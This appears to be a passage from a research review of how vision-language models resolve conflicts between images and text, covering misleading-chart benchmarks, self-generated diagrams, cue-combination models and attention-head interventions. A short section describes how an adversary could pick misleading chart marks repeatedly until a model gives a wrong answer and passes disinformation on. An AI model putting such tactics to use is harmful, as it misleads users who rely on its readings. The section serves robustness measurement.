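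Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024 on 143 questions about misleading charts and 124 about ordinary charts. Accuracy averaged 26.4% on the misleading charts, 23.8 points lower than on the ordinary ones and barely above the 25.6% expected from guessing. The models averaged 25.1% on charts with truncated axes and 28.1% on charts with inverted axes.

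Newer models did better but still scored much lower on misleading charts than on ordinary ones. GPT-5 scored 89.5% on the ordinary charts and 55.9% on the misleading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 19, scored 71.8% and 39.9%. GPT-5 kept about 62% of its accuracy on the misleading charts, compared with 95.6% on Distract-Bench. The questions are different, but such a large contrast suggests that distorting what a model has to read is much more harmful than adding an irrelevant mark beside it.

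Those two sets of charts come with different questions, which could explain some of the gap. A smaller set, CHARTOM, avoids this problem by pairing each of its 56 questions with an ordinary and a misleading chart of the same data. On the misleading charts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 23.2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 62.5% to 37.5%. People's accuracy fell from 89% to 49%, so these charts mislead people about as badly.

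To test truncated axes, Tonglet and colleagues took charts from an earlier study of human readers and asked the models to rate what each chart showed, such as the size of a difference, on a scale from 1 to 6. The ratings for truncated charts differed significantly from those for ordinary charts of the same data, for both bar and line charts. The test used only one pair of charts of each type, so the result is preliminary.

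A model can answer a question about a misleading chart incorrectly because it misreads the values, or because it reads them correctly but then goes by how the chart looks. To distinguish these causes, Tonglet and colleagues had models write out the data behind each chart as a table. InternVL2.5-8B produced a correct table for 81.0% of the charts with truncated axes but only 15.4% of those with inverted axes. Errors on inverted axes are therefore mostly misreadings, at least in this model. It could usually recover the numbers from charts with truncated axes, so the low scores on those charts probably have more to do with how models use the values they read.

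They then gave three models the tables that the models themselves had extracted, alongside the misleading charts. Accuracy hardly changed. When a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered from the same tables without the charts, it did much better:

| Model that extracted the table | Chart only | Chart and table | Table only (answered by Qwen2.5-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 22.4% | 28.0% | 42.0% |
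| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5% | 21.0% | 39.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8% | 25.9% | 44.1% |

Tonglet and colleagues conclude that the models were biased towards the image. This is the chart result closest to visual override, because the model had its own numbers in text and still did little better than with the chart alone.

Better reasoning is unlikely to explain the text-only model's advantage, because on ordinary charts it scored 41.1% to 52.4% from the tables, while the three VLMs scored 48.4% to 57.3% from the charts. However, some of the gain is spurious, because the model sometimes got the right answer from a wrong table. In a manual check of 30 misleading charts, this happened in 10% to 20% of cases, typically when the correct answer was "not enough information" and the faulty table had left something out.

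Asking for a chain of thought didn't remove the errors. In another sample of 30 misleading charts, Tonglet and colleagues attributed 14 to 18 of each model's answers to the misleading feature and three or four to faulty mathematics.

### Diagrams that a model draws for itself

Some models can both read and generate images, so they can draw a diagram and then use it to answer a question. If the drawing is wrong, the model has created its own misleading figure. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniG2U-Bench*, compared direct answers with answers given after the model had made a drawing. The model still had the original image when it answered, so a faulty drawing did not remove any of the original information. The table covers 200 geometry problems and 100 questions about charts.

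| Model | Geometry, direct | Geometry, after drawing | Charts, direct | Charts, after drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 23.5% | 16.5% | 90.0% | 32.0% |
| OneCAT-3B | 17.0% | 8.5% | 76.7% | 74.0% |
| ILLUME+ | 7.5% | 2.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Show-o2 | 11.0% | 9.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| OmniGen2 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% |
| Bagel | 29.0% | 30.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| GPT-4o with an image tool | 27.0% | 27.0% | 58.0% | 60.0% |

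OneCAT-3B solved half as many geometry problems after drawing. Ovis-U1 answered 90% of chart questions correctly from the original chart, but lost almost two-thirds of that accuracy when it also had its own picture. Wen and colleagues describe generated diagrams with wrong angles, missing labels and inconsistent scales, and suggest that a model may treat such a diagram as ground truth. *Thinking with Constructions* (2026) reports similar cases from MathCanvas-7B, which drew curved lines where it needed straight ones, inferred properties that the real figure didn't have, and based its later reasoning on them.

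The quality of the drawings partly fits this explanation. GPT-4o rated, from 1 to 5, how well each geometry drawing carried out the intended plan. Bagel's drawings averaged 3.05 and those from GPT-4o's own image tool averaged 4.69, and neither system lost accuracy in geometry. The other five systems averaged between 1.00 and 1.80, and all lost accuracy. But Show-o2 had the worst drawings and lost only two points, so it may have made little use of them. A second image might also have lowered some models' accuracy whatever it showed. Testing the models with a blank image or a correct diagram in place of their own drawings would help distinguish these effects.

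Drawing helps with some tasks. Bagel solved 2.1% of the mazes when it answered directly and 28.1% when it drew each step, probably because the pictures recorded its position. In geometry, even good drawings helped little. GPT-4o's drawings nearly always matched the plan, but its accuracy stayed at 27.0%.

*Solving Is Not Drawing* (2026) tested models on writing code to draw the figures for 954 olympiad geometry problems and found a pronounced gap between solving the problems and drawing them accurately. A model could therefore be able to solve a problem and still produce a figure that misleads it. Code has an advantage over a generated picture because a program can check whether two lines meet at a right angle before the model relies on them.

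### When someone chooses the misleading cue

Tonglet and colleagues warn that people could use misleading charts to spread disinformation, because a model that misreads a chart may pass the false conclusion on to its users. Such a chart can be hard to flag as false because every number in it may be correct.

Average accuracy also understates the risk when someone chooses a mark deliberately. Each Distract-Bench problem has one mark, chosen without testing it on GPT-5, and GPT-5 got about 4% fewer problems right with the marks than without them. Someone who wants a wrong answer can try several marks and keep one that works. If each mark had an independent 4% chance of making a correct answer wrong, at least one of 20 would succeed 56% of the time (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since a model may solve some problems whatever the picture contains, but the risk would still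 be higher than the average suggests. Worst-case accuracy across many marks on the same problem would be a better measure.

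## Measurements of how reliance shifts when a source is harder to read

In the polynomial experiments, models relied more on the plot as the equations got harder, but harder equations also came with busier plots and smaller contradictions. Several groups have since varied the quality of one source in small steps while keeping the other fixed. Their measurements help explain why the same model can follow an image in one task and text in another.

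### Uncertainty and the balance point

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, tested six open models on questions about the colour of a shape. They drew 14 pictures for each of 400 sets. The easiest picture shows only the shape, and the hardest shows it tiny among 70 others. For each set, they also wrote three sentences that give a different colour from the pictures. One states the colour outright ("The triangle is blue"), another gives it by reference to a second object, and the hardest relies on general knowledge, such as the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings.

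The researchers showed the model each source alone and measured its uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token y. Entropy is zero if the model is sure of one token, and it rises as the model spreads the probability over more of them. They then compared the two sources:

relative uncertainty = 2(H_text − H_image) / (H_text + H_image)

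If the entropy is 0.5 from the text and 1.5 from the image, the relative uncertainty is 2(0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −1, which means the model's uncertainty is lower for the text.

In all six models, the chance of following the text fell steadily as the text's relative uncertainty rose. The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed each source half the time. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, so they followed the image unless the text was clearly easier. The LLaVA models had balance points near or above zero.

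The balance point can rank models differently from a simple count of answers. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2-VL reading these particular pictures better. Qwen2.5-VL had the lower balance point, which means it kept following the image even when the text was much easier.

The balance point moved considerably when Zhang and colleagues switched to other sets of questions, so their description of it as a model's inherent preference is too strong. The scale also does not show how sure a model is overall. Entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same −1 as entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, although in the first case the model is almost certain of both answers. The downward trend is better supported, since it held for both high-entropy and low-entropy questions.

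The researchers also examined how the preference forms inside the network. They used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activity into the word the model would produce if it stopped there, and counted how often that word switched between the two answers. LLaVA-1.6-7B switched an average of 1.43 times on conflicts near its balance point and 0.71 times on the rest. Switches were even rarer when the sentence described a different object, so nothing conflicted (0.35 for LLaVA-1.5-7B).

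Zhang and colleagues believe this wavering explains why a model's answers are split near the balance point. The wavering could equally be another symptom of a near tie. If two answers have almost the same score, small changes from layer to layer are enough to swap their ranking, whether or not the swapping affects the final choice.

### A rule borrowed from human perception

Barua and colleagues recount a similar debate in psychology about the human senses. Psychologists first explained conflicts between senses as one sense dominating another. In the ventriloquism effect, for example, a voice seems to come from whatever mouth is moving. Later, researchers found that touch could take over when they blurred what people saw. Ernst and Banks (2002) and others then explained both results with a single rule, that people combine their senses and weight each by its reliability.

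Barua and colleagues apply the same idea to VLMs. Suppose a passage t supports answer T and an image v supports answer I. Bayes' rule gives the odds between the two answers after seeing both sources:

P(T | t, v) / P(I | t, v) = [P(t, v | T) / P(t, v | I)] × [P(T) / P(I)]

The last factor is the odds before seeing either source. The factor before it compares how well each answer would explain the passage and the image together. To split it in two, Barua and colleagues assume that the sources are independent once the answer is fixed:

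P(t, v | T) = P(t | T) × P(v | T), and likewise for I

Taking logarithms then turns the products into a sum:

log [P(T | t, v) / P(I | t, v)] = log [P(t | T) / P(t | I)] + log [P(v | T) / P(v | I)] + log [P(T) / P(I)]

The left side is the joint log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers. It is zero when the answers are equally probable, positive when the text's answer is more probable and negative when the image's answer is more probable. The right side contains the text evidence, the image evidence and the prior.

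An ideal observer would count both kinds of evidence in full. People don't always do so, and psychologists had to add weights to their models to fit how people behave. Barua and colleagues do the same for VLMs:

joint log-odds = text weight × text evidence + image weight × image evidence + prior

Evidence strength is specific to each passage or picture. To measure it, the researchers show the model that source alone, compute the log-odds between the two answers, and subtract the log-odds with neither source present. The modality weight is how heavily the model counts that evidence when both sources are present, and it stays the same across questions.

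In an invented example, a model has a text weight of 0.6, an image weight of 1.0 and a prior of zero. A plot gives image evidence of −1.0, and an easy equation gives text evidence of 2.0:

0.6 × 2.0 + 1.0 × (−1.0) + 0 = +0.2

The text wins, with a probability of about 55%. A harder equation gives text evidence of only 1.0:

0.6 × 1.0 + 1.0 × (−1.0) + 0 = −0.4

The model now follows the image with a probability of about 60%. A count of its answers would show a switch from following the text to following the image, but its weights never changed. It gave images more weight than text throughout, even when it followed the text.

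### Testing the rule

Barua and colleagues tested the rule on 2,765 conflicts about scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred each image at six levels and replaced words in each passage with random ones at six levels, giving 36 combinations. They estimated the weights only from combinations with at most one degraded source, then used them to predict the log-odds on new questions with both sources degraded.

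The table shows R², the share of the variation in the log-odds that each prediction accounts for, where 1 would be perfect.

| Model | Surer source only | Both sources, weights of 1 | Both sources, fitted weights | Fitted weights plus interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
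| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.690 |

With fitted weights, the rule reached an R² of 0.80 to 0.86 for three models and 0.69 for Gemma3. A rule that uses only the more certain source fit much worse, so the less certain source still affects these models' preferences.

The interaction term lets the weight of the text depend on how strongly the image points to an answer. If a model relied less on a passage when a clear picture contradicted it, this term should improve the predictions, but it added at most 0.001. In a separate comparison, a random forest, which can fit patterns of almost any shape, beat the simple rule by at most 0.015.

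This suggests that disagreement itself barely changes how these models combine the sources. A passage shifts the answer about as much when the picture it contradicts is clear as when it is blurred. That would be a poor way to handle contradictions, since a person who saw a clear photograph with a contradictory caption would probably doubt one of them. But none of the 2,765 items pairs an image with a passage that agrees with it, so the experiment only compares strong conflicts with weak ones and can't rule out a difference between conflict and agreement.

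The weights also carried over to other kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out part of each image and rewrote each passage to support its answer more and more vaguely, so that a mention of "Rossignol" skis eventually became a description of someone skiing down an icy slope. The old weights predicted the new preferences almost as well as newly fitted weights did, with R² values within 0.021 of each other. This is perhaps the best evidence that the weights reflect a real property of a model, because vague and garbled sentences have little in common except that both support the answer less.

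The study has limits that matter for visual override. It measures a forced choice between two answers, so a model cannot report the mismatch. When Barua and colleagues let the models reason before choosing, the choice matched the log-odds in 75% to 82% of cases, excluding cases where swapping the labels on the two options changed the answer. The models are small. Three larger ones, with up to 12 billion parameters, gave similar fits (0.76 to 0.87) but are still far smaller than leading models. The study includes no algebra tasks, and the passage usually states its answer, so the rule remains untested where a model has to calculate one of the two answers.

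### Strong evidence or a heavy weight

Before any degradation, the text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence in every model and question set. The design partly explains this, because a sentence that names the answer takes less interpretation than a photograph. Much of the "blind faith in text" that Deng and colleagues reported could have the same cause.

Qwen3.5-4B, for example, slightly favoured the image on documents and clearly favoured the text on real-world scenes. The table gives its average evidence on undamaged inputs, before and after multiplying by the fitted weights.

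| Questions about | Text evidence | Image evidence | Weighted text | Weighted image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4.36 | −3.03 | +2.36 | −2.48 |
| Photographs | 6.13 | −3.01 | +2.61 | −2.28 |
| Real-world scenes | 4.77 | −1.65 | +2.27 | −1.17 |

The text's contribution is almost the same for documents and real-world scenes, but the image's contribution is less than half as large for scenes as for documents. The model followed the text on scenes mainly because it got less information from the images. Telling it to trust images more would not address that cause, so improving its vision would probably help more.

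The smaller Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma3 models mostly gave text equal or greater weight, with ratios of text weight to image weight between 0.96 and 1.45. In the larger versions, the ratios fell to between 0.80 and 1.03. Qwen3.5 gave images more weight, by a similar margin at both sizes. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that larger models give text more weight.

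A separate study used the same rule on other models. Basavaraj and Chandel (2026), in *The Illusion of Grounding*, paired photographs with documents that name the wrong object, colour or spatial relation, and estimated the weights of four open models:

| Model | Text weight ÷ image weight |
|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.94 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.23 |
| LLaVA-Interleave-0.5B | 1.32 |

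Both weights were below 1 in all four models, so each source had less influence when the two were presented together than when it was presented alone. Barua and colleagues mostly found the same. Noise in the evidence measurements could produce this result by itself, because it pulls estimated weights towards zero, but the weights stayed between 0.59 and 0.90 after Basavaraj and Chandel corrected for it.

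They also paired items to separate a preference for a source from a preference for an answer. For example, one photograph shows a dog and its document claims a cat, while the partner photograph shows a cat and its document claims a dog. A model that answers "cat" both times has followed the text once and the image once, and probably just favours "cat". Each model gave the same answer to both items in between 28% and 41% of pairs. LLaVA-1.6 did so as often as it followed the text in both. In the additive rule such habits are part of the prior, and a study that ignores the prior would count them as trust in one of the sources.

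### Blending, switching and over-trusting a poor image

The log-odds can shift smoothly even if each answer comes from only one source. At log-odds of +0.2, the model still gives one answer, which is the text's about 55% of the time. Questions with numerical answers can show whether models ever give a value between the text's and the image's.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which six models estimated the position of a marker on a ruled line from a picture and a sentence that disagreed slightly. The picture showed the marker as a more or less fuzzy blob, and the sentence gave a narrow or wide range for its position. All six models relied more on the picture when an ideal observer would, but they adjusted too little, from 11% of the ideal adjustment in the worst model to 82% in the best.

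Between 39% and 78% of the answers were exactly the midpoint of the range in the sentence. A model with an average image weight of 0.3 may therefore be copying the text on most trials and reading the picture on the rest, without blending the two, so the average may describe any single trial poorly. This doesn't contradict Barua and colleagues, whose rule predicts preferences between two fixed answers.

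Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, ran similar tests on nine models but blurred only the images. In one task, a model estimates the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect when the path was described in words, and much less accurate when it was shown in a picture. Given both, the model should have nearly ignored the picture, but it gave the picture too much weight.

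This measurement is the closest in this group to visual override, although the picture was accurate. As in variant 07 of the parabola problem, the picture was less precise than the words, and it apparently spoiled a nearly perfect answer. Ma and colleagues had set GPT-5 Mini's reasoning to the lowest level, and they attribute its success with text to the little reasoning that remained. A picture might have disrupted that reasoning without the model using it as evidence, so an unrelated picture would have been a useful control.

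Ma and colleagues also found a counterexample to simple addition. When given both sources, Llama-4 Maverick did better than the best reliability-weighted average of its answers from each source alone, and a random forest fitted its behaviour better than any linear rule. The model was estimating quantities rather than choosing between two answers, so the result doesn't refute the rule for log-odds. But it suggests that some larger models combine sources in more complicated ways than the small models Barua and colleagues tested.

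### Arithmetic problems and charts pull in opposite directions

Ghosh and colleagues found that the task affects which modality causes the bigger change when damaged. This suggests that models don't simply rely on one modality more than the other, since damaging that one should then always have the bigger effect.

Besides mismatched pairs of arithmetic problems, the researchers built a second set of conflicts, ChartQA-Conflict, from real charts. For each chart, they wrote a report that gives a different value. In one item, the chart gives California's 2019 poverty rate as 11.8% and the report gives it as 14.8%. Two of the researchers checked every item and removed one whose report didn't support its answer, leaving 229 conflicts.

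They then damaged one source at a time. At the heaviest level, they blurred the image, added noise and lowered the contrast, or deleted or replaced about 35% of the characters in the text. For six open models, they measured how far the preference moved towards the undamaged source. Their score is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token, which is almost the same as the log-odds that Barua and colleagues use. The table gives the median shifts on GSM8K, the larger of two arithmetic collections, and on the charts.

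| Model | Arithmetic, image damaged | Arithmetic, text damaged | Charts, image damaged | Charts, text damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.06 | 1.19 | 2.96 | 1.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 1.01 | 3.24 | 1.78 |
| Idefics3-8B | 0.75 | 4.84 | 7.38 | 4.48 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2.75 | 1.51 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.01 | 0.65 | 1.98 | 1.59 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 0.06 | 1.40 | 3.45 | 2.56 |

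On arithmetic, five of the six models shifted their reliance more when the text was damaged than when the image was. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, responded about equally to both kinds of damage on GSM8K and slightly more to damaged images on SVAMP, the smaller collection. On charts, all six models shifted more when the image was damaged.

Most of the reversal comes from the effect of damaging the image, which rose from almost nothing for arithmetic problems to several units for charts. Damaging the text had a fairly similar effect in both tasks, though in two models the effect was smaller for charts. Making the picture of an arithmetic problem illegible hardly changed the preference of four models, which suggests that the picture had contributed very little to it.

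The scoring may be part of the reason. Ghosh and colleagues scored the two answers directly, with no chain of thought, and few small models can solve a multi-step word problem that way. The scores favoured the same source as the models' written answers in 75.4% of the arithmetic cases that allowed a comparison. The prompt also matters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B responded more strongly to damaged text when the prompt presented the text as the problem and the picture as an attachment, but neutral labels removed nearly all of that difference.

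Ghosh and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the reversal. The first was that heavy blur destroys more information in a chart than in a picture of text. They divided the shifts in preference by the accuracy a model lost to each kind of damage when it had only that source, and the arithmetic and chart results still pointed in opposite directions. The second was that models treat bars and axes differently from printed words. When the researchers replaced each chart with an image of a table containing the same numbers, all six models still shifted more when the image was damaged, so the effect doesn't require the chart's graphical form.

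The tasks still differ in several ways. The chart and the report contain answers to the same question, while the arithmetic sources are unrelated problems. The report also gives its value directly, so a model only has to find the right entry.

Two newer commercial models, GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash, gave the same result on charts. Ghosh and colleagues could score only the models' written answers, so the scores have a ceiling. With a lightly damaged report, GPT-5.6-Luna followed the chart in 98.5% of the answers that matched either source, and Gemini-3.5-Flash did so in 94.3%. Damaging the report further could barely raise these figures, but damaging the chart could lower them a lot. The open models' scores have no such ceiling, so they are better evidence of the reversal.

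Of the models from leading companies, the researchers ran only GPT-5.6-Luna on arithmetic. It moved towards the clean source by 32 percentage points when the image was damaged and by 61 when the text was, in line with most of the open models. Its direction also reversed between charts and arithmetic, so the reversal is less likely to be specific to small models. The one exception on charts was InternVL2-8B, an older open model for which the researchers had only written answers. It shifted more when the report was damaged.

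### Can one rule explain both findings?

The additive rule can explain the reversal without any change in a model's weights. Under the rule, damaging a source moves the log-odds by the weight of that source multiplied by the evidence lost. Take the earlier weights of 0.6 for text and 1.0 for images, and suppose that damage removes these invented amounts of evidence:

| Task | Text evidence lost | Shift | Image evidence lost | Shift |
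|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 2.0 | 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Charts | 2.0 | 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 × 3.0 = 3.0 |

The model responds more to damaged text on arithmetic and more to damaged images on charts, as most of the real models did. But different weights could produce the same shifts. If every kind of damage removed 2.0 units of evidence, image weights of 0.25 on arithmetic and 1.5 on charts would also give shifts of 0.5 and 3.0.

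To choose between these explanations, researchers need to measure the model's log-odds between the same two answers from each source alone, at every level of damage. Ghosh and colleagues instead measured accuracy from each source alone, which is a poor substitute. In *Beyond Modality Preference*, for instance, blurring the images lowered one model's accuracy without text from 85% to 65%, but lowered how often it followed the image when the sources conflicted from 47% to 3%.

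Stable weights are the better guess until someone takes that measurement. In experiments by Barua and colleagues, a model's image weight differed by at most about a third between documents, photographs and real-world scenes, while the alternative above requires a sixfold difference. But none of the questions involved arithmetic, and a model could weigh sources quite differently when it has to calculate.

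The same gap affects the earlier finding by Pezeshkpour and colleagues that harder equations make models rely more on the plot. Barua and colleagues point out that harder equations may supply weaker evidence under fixed weights, or may change the weights themselves, and that measuring the text and image evidence at each level of difficulty would show which is happening. In the invented example, the harder equation halved the text evidence and the joint log-odds fell from +0.2 to −0.4, as expected with fixed weights. If the evidence were the same but the joint log-odds were −0.8, the text weight would have to be 0.2 instead of 0.6.

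The colour experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives some support to the explanation based on evidence. Their harder sentences were legible but took more steps to work out, as a harder equation does, and models relied more on the image as their uncertainty about the text, measured by entropy, rose. However, entropy doesn't measure how far a source favours one answer over the other, and recalling a butterfly's colour is a very different task from factoring a quartic.

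These studies measure evidence before the model has worked anything out, so studying visual override would also require measurements later in the response. Once a model has written "x = 0.01", that line is part of its context, and the text evidence should be far stronger than at the start. Measuring the log-odds again after each step would show whether the calculation ever moved the model firmly towards the right answer, and at which step the image reversed that shift.

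## Evidence from the network's internal activity

Log-odds show which answer a model favors but not how the network arrives at it. To study this process, researchers use open-weight models, whose internal vectors they can record and alter while the model runs. Recording the vectors gives only correlational evidence, so researchers alter them to look for causal evidence. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) likewise distinguishes interventions from probes, which test only whether information can be decoded.

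### An image against a caption

Hua and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each on images with mismatched captions, such as a photograph of a dog captioned "A photo of a cat". They asked either what was in the image or what the caption described, so every question had a definite right answer.

Their probes could recover both labels, so they measured which label dominated the network's activity. They grouped the internal vectors into clusters without using the labels. If all the dog pictures end up in one cluster whatever their captions, the image dominates. They scored the match between the clusters and each set of labels with the V-measure, which runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match), and took the difference:

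gap = V(source the question asks about) − V(other source)

When asked about images, Qwen2.5-VL had a gap of +0.567 and an accuracy of 91.7% on Pascal VOC, a set of everyday photographs. On CIFAR-100, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, its gap was −0.277 and its accuracy 31.4%. Its activity on CIFAR-100 was organized by caption, even though the questions were about the images. The correlation between gap and accuracy was 0.94 across all models, datasets and question types.

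That figure is weaker evidence than it seems because it comes from the last layer. The model turns that layer's activity directly into a word, so examples that lead to the answer "cat" should have similar activity there, whatever caused the answer. On CIFAR-100, the captions also dominated in earlier layers, which is more informative but still only a correlation.

Hua and colleagues looked for causes by multiplying the output of one attention head at a time by a constant between −10 and 10. Some heads pushed answers towards the image and others towards the caption, regardless of the question. "Router heads" pushed answers towards whichever source the question asked about. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when one head of each kind is amplified tenfold.

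| Head amplified | Pascal VOC, asked about image | Pascal VOC, asked about caption | CIFAR-100, asked about image | CIFAR-100, asked about caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 86.0% | 31.4% | 98.4% |
| Router head | 95.2% | 92.3% | 40.6% | 97.5% |
| Image head | 96.3% | 55.0% | 41.5% | 89.0% |
| Caption head | 73.5% | 96.3% | 24.5% | 98.8% |

A single head can therefore have a large effect. Amplifying the image head lowered the model's score on questions about Pascal VOC captions by 31 points. But tenfold amplification takes a head far outside its normal range, so the result doesn't show how much the head normally contributes. Intervening on the router head also didn't fix the failure on CIFAR-100, where the model still got 59% of the image questions wrong.

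Hua and colleagues chose these heads based on how much they improved results on Pascal VOC, so the other four datasets are a fairer test. The router head raised accuracy on image questions in all four. On caption questions, it raised accuracy in one and lowered it in three, two of them by less than a point.

### An image against stored knowledge

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied conflicts between a picture and common knowledge. They paired pictures of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences, such as a picture of a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT-7B gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and made "sun" the most likely next word, at 26%.

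The researchers applied the logit lens to the output of each attention head to see which of the two answers it favoured. Only a small share of heads strongly favoured either answer, and most of these were in the final layers. The 20 heads that most favoured the picture's answer directed 61% of their attention to the image, compared with 29% for the 20 that most favoured the known answer and 22% for heads in general.

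They then changed the attention of both groups at the point where the model produces its answer:

- **Picture-favouring heads:** attention to the image × (1 − λ)
- **Knowledge-favouring heads:** attention to the text × (1 + λ)

With λ = 0.5, for example, the first group loses half of its attention to the image and the second group's attention to the text grows by half. Positive values of λ raised LLaVA-NeXT's share of knowledge-based answers from 27% to as much as 74%, and negative values cut it to 16%. In Gemma3-12B the share peaked at 83%, up from a baseline listed as 24% in one part of the paper and 18% in another. The causal effects are large, but the researchers changed both groups together, so the results don't show how much each group contributed.

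Reducing the picture-favouring heads' attention to the image did not affect performance on a simple test of whether objects were present in a photograph. Ortu and colleagues conclude that the model uses these heads specifically for conflicts. Other heads may also supply the same information when the question is easy.

"Sun" is a valid way to finish a sentence about that picture, so following the image isn't an error there. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) tested questions for which it is an error. The study showed five models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked questions such as "What color is a strawberry usually?" The models answered correctly 92% to 96% of the time when the objects had their normal colours. With recoloured objects, accuracy fell to between 17.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) and 55.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B). Of these internal studies,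 this one comes closest to visual override, because the models can answer the question correctly but often follow the misleading image instead. However, the correct answer comes from memory rather than a calculation.

To find the parts responsible, Lietzow and colleagues used activation patching, which copies a piece of internal activity from one run of a model into another. They ran each model twice on the same blue strawberry, asking about its colour "here" in one run and the "usual" colour in the other. They then copied one component at a time between the runs and measured how far the answer moved:

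restoration = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_source − Δ_target)

Δ is the model's score for "red" minus its score for "blue". The source run supplies the copied activity, and the target run receives it. Suppose Δ is −5 in the "here" run (the source) and +3 in the "usual" run (the target). If copying one head's output from the source into the target lowers the target's Δ to −1, the restoration is (−1 − 3)/(−5 − 3) = 0.5, so that head alone moves Δ halfway to its source value.

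The researchers identified between 8 and 24 important attention heads per model, mostly in the second half of the network. Setting the output of all these heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the correct "usual" answers but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the correct "here" answers. They conclude that these models answer from the image by default and need a few specific heads to answer from knowledge instead.

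The tests covered only objects for which a model had answered both questions correctly, so they explain how a model avoids being misled by the picture but not why it fails on other objects. The same heads may be too weak when it fails. Researchers could test this directly by amplifying those heads in the failed cases and checking whether "blue" changes back to "red".

The results also depend on how the heads were selected. Because the two runs differed only in the question, some of the heads may just carry the word "usually". When Lietzow and colleagues selected heads by changing the picture instead, removing them altered between 1.8% and 40.6% of the "here" answers, depending on the model. That is still below the 68% to 96% in the main experiment, but it suggests that answers based on the image are easier to disrupt than they first appeared. The asymmetry also appeared with conflicts that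 weren't about colour, though this was based on only 17 to 33 examples per model.

### A false count against a visible one

Rudman and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied the reverse case. They tested three models, first checking that the model could count the objects in a picture correctly, then asking it to describe a false number of them, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. The models usually gave the true number when the picture had two to four objects, but with more than four they went along with the false number up to 80% or 90% of the time. One described 59 cats in a picture of nine. The models were less sure of their counts for larger groups, which fits the earlier finding that weaker image evidence makes models follow the text more.

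The researchers looked for heads whose removal restored the true count. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average, which erases the head's information about the particular input. They then removed the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. For comparison, they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers. The table gives the share of answers that repeated the false number and, in the last two columns, the share that gave the true one.

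| Model | False number, intact | Random heads removed | Selected heads removed | True number, intact | Selected heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 42.6% | 37.8% | 1.4% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.5% | 54.6% | 3.2% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 64.1% | 58.3% | 10.2% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary counting worsened by at most about a point, and in LLaVA-OneVision it improved by more than four points. Removing the same heads also made the models much less likely to repeat a false colour, so the heads aren't specific to numbers.

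Many of the heads were in the first two layers, and the most important ones were in the first. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision components but the same underlying language model, and their top two heads were identical. Rudman and colleagues infer that the copying comes mainly from the language model. If so, removing these heads may only stop the false number from getting far enough through the network to affect the answer, without changing how the model weighs text against an image.

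Removing the heads that copy from text protects a model against false text, but it could conceivably make the model more likely to drop its own correct working when an image contradicts it. A model that has written "x = 0.01" must carry that number forward to its final answer, and it may use these heads to do so. After the removal, the three models could still repeat a sentence on request at least 96% of the time, but this does not show that they could still reuse a calculated result.

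The random heads in this experiment are an important control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B in 12 ways by their attention to relevant parts of an image, and took the top 100 from each ranking. They forced those heads to attend to the part of the image that held either the right answer or a wrong one. This shifted the model's answers no more than doing the same to random heads from the same layers. They also cut each set of heads off from the image, and for two of the 12 sets this did far more damage than for any of 250 random sets.

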